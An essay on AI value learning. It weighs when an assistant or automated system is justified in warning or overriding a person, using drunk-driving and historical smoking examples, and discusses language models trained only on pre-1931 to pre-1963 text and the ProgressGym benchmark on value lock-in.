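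Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a general-purpose assistant should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people affected, rather than try to satisfy an estimate of each user's preferences. A good human assistant might mention the kidney study and then order the drink if asked. A system that followed a standard like that would not have to work out what Emma most deeply wants. It would still need some estimate of whether the warning is true, because a good assistant would not pass on every scare.

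### When someone else may get hurt

The calculation changes if the person choosing is not the only one at risk. Suppose a car has an alcohol sensor and estimates a 30% chance that the driver is over the legal limit. He has to pay for a taxi if the car wrongly refuses to start, but he may kill someone if it wrongly lets him drive. If letting him drive drunk is nine times as bad as stopping him when he is sober, after allowing for how rarely a drunk journey ends in a death, the car should refuse to start whenever the chance that he is over the limit is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. At 30%, it should refuse.

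The driver's own wishes are also largely irrelevant. For Emma, the assistant multiplied 81% by 70% because she was entitled to accept the danger to her kidneys. A driver is not entitled to accept a danger to pedestrians, so only the chance that he is unsafe matters. Asking him doesn't help much either, because he may be too drunk to judge.

When the threshold is low, people are tempted to describe any habit they dislike as a threat to others. Campaigners made this kind of claim when they said cigarettes led boys into crime. If programmers accept a vague harm to society as a large *F*, a system will override people because of labels that are probably false. Both the claim that a choice harms other people and the size of the harm therefore need their own evidence, such as the measurements researchers have made of each for drunk driving.

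### What a learner would have concluded in 1950

A value learner that inferred what people wanted directly from their behaviour in 1950 would have concluded that they wanted a lot of cigarettes. Adding their stated opinions would not have helped much, since most people thought smoking was normal.

Text from the period did contain warnings. Kress (1931), in *The Cigarette as the Physician Sees It*, quoted someone in baseball who said that boys who kept smoking rarely amounted to anything, and printed advice against smoking from the football player Red Grange. A learner that gave more weight to respected sources would probably have dismissed these warnings. *Women and Smoke*, a 1929 newspaper report, describes how the *Journal of the American Medical Association* correctly pointed out that there was no evidence for a claim that 60% of babies born to cigarette smokers died before the age of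 two.

By the early 1950s the scientific evidence on smoking was much better, but everyday writing did not yet reflect it. A light-hearted 1953 magazine review of a radio programme, *Tobacco Road*, contained the remark that smoking "seems so absolutely necessary to countless people". A system that averaged the opinions in such material would have given its users cigarettes for years after Doll and Hill's first study.

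A system that used evidence as well as opinion might have done better. It would have needed to start from the share of accepted habits that do serious harm, which nobody knows. The 58% figure applies only to warnings, and society had issued no agreed warning about smoking. Suppose the system assumed that the share was 5%, and that the results of the 1950 case-control studies were 20 times as likely if smoking did serious harm as if it did not. Its estimate of the chance that smoking was seriously harmful would have risen from 5% to 51%.

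If 70% of smokers would want to stop on learning this, the chance that a given smoker was making a mistake by his own standards was about 36%. At the costs used for Emma, the system should have told him about the studies and asked what he wanted to do, rather than hiding his cigarettes. That seems about right for 1950, when a smoker was unlikely to have heard of the findings but had good reason to want to know them. The answer depends on the invented starting figure of 5%. A system that started at 1% would have reached only 17%, and about 12% after allowing for smokers who would carry on anyway, so it would have said nothing until the cohort studies appeared.

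### Models that have read only old books

Researchers can now try something close to this experiment, because several groups have trained language models only on text from before a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on text up to 1913. They also describe Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and a set of much smaller models with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963.

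These dates fall on both sides of the 1950 studies. Nobody seems to have published a test of such models on smoking, but one would not be hard to design. Luo and colleagues measure how surprising a sentence is to a model by the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of it. Using descriptions of 2,344 historical events, they found that models trained on old text needed more bits per byte for events after their cutoff. A test on smoking could use the same measure to compare "Smoking causes cancer of the lung" with "Smoking calms the nerves", and see how the gap changes between a model from 1946 and one from 1963.

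Modern knowledge can easily leak in and spoil such a test. Talkie learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and some details of the Second World War, because later material got past the filters. Levine and his colleagues also used a modern AI model to judge Talkie's answers while training it to hold a conversation, which they admit made its behaviour less true to the period. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid that problem by training their model on answers built almost entirely from words in the historical documents, but they say that removing all leakage is still difficult. Even a few later pages about lung cancer could make a model of 1946 seem wiser about smoking than people were at the time.

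Even a clean result would describe what people published, which can differ from what they believed. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well language models represent the past, warns that written records are a biased sample of past behaviour. Anti-cigarette campaigners wrote tracts and manufacturers wrote advertisements, but millions of people smoked and wrote nothing about it.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people chat with either talkie or a current model and then guess whether it would call various situations good, bad or neither. Those who chatted with talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral. The two models differed in size and fluency as well as in date, so the effect may not come entirely from talkie's old opinions. Yakura and colleagues also say that talking to such a model doesn't establish what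 people in 1930 thought.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, observes that researchers usually treat the gap between a model's training and its use as a defect to minimise. A recent cutoff does not solve the problem of mistaken values, because a model trained on everything published up to this morning still learns the mistakes people have not yet recognised, and its training data includes no later text that reveals them.

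### Learning from change instead of opinion

If present opinion is unreliable, a system might try to learn how opinion improves. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as a defence against *value lock-in*, in which AI systems entrench the beliefs of their time. An assistant learns from people that a practice is fine and repeats this to millions of users. Those users' answers then become the training data for the next assistant. Suppose 10% of people in 1950 had doubts about smoking, and assistants talked half of them out of it. The next assistant would find doubts in only 5% of people and would be even more reassuring about smoking.

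To study this, Qiu and colleagues made 18 historical models, a large and a small one for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. A learner's three tasks are to keep up with values as they change, predict where they will go next, and interact with a simulated population without holding back its progress. Unlike talkie, these are modern models with extra training on old text, so even the medieval ones were first trained on a great deal of text about the modern world.

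A bigger problem is that the scoring assumes later opinion is better. In the prediction task, a learner does well if its values come close to those of later centuries, and later centuries count for more. This makes sense for slavery, where almost everyone now agrees that opinion improved, but the record contains clear exceptions. In 1944 Abramson warned against putting babies to sleep on their fronts, yet a learner that correctly predicted the next thirty years of childcare advice would have recommended that position.

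ProgressGym moves in steps of a century, so it would miss that episode, since the bad advice came and went in about forty years. For labels that make factual claims, programmers could score a learner against later evidence instead of later opinion. They would give it only what people knew in, say, 1955, ask how likely each common habit was to do serious harm, and compare its answers with what researchers eventually found. The test would have to include habits that people accepted as well as those they condemned, because otherwise the learner could score well by agreeing with every warning. This would not work for purely moral labels, which have no later measurement to compare against.
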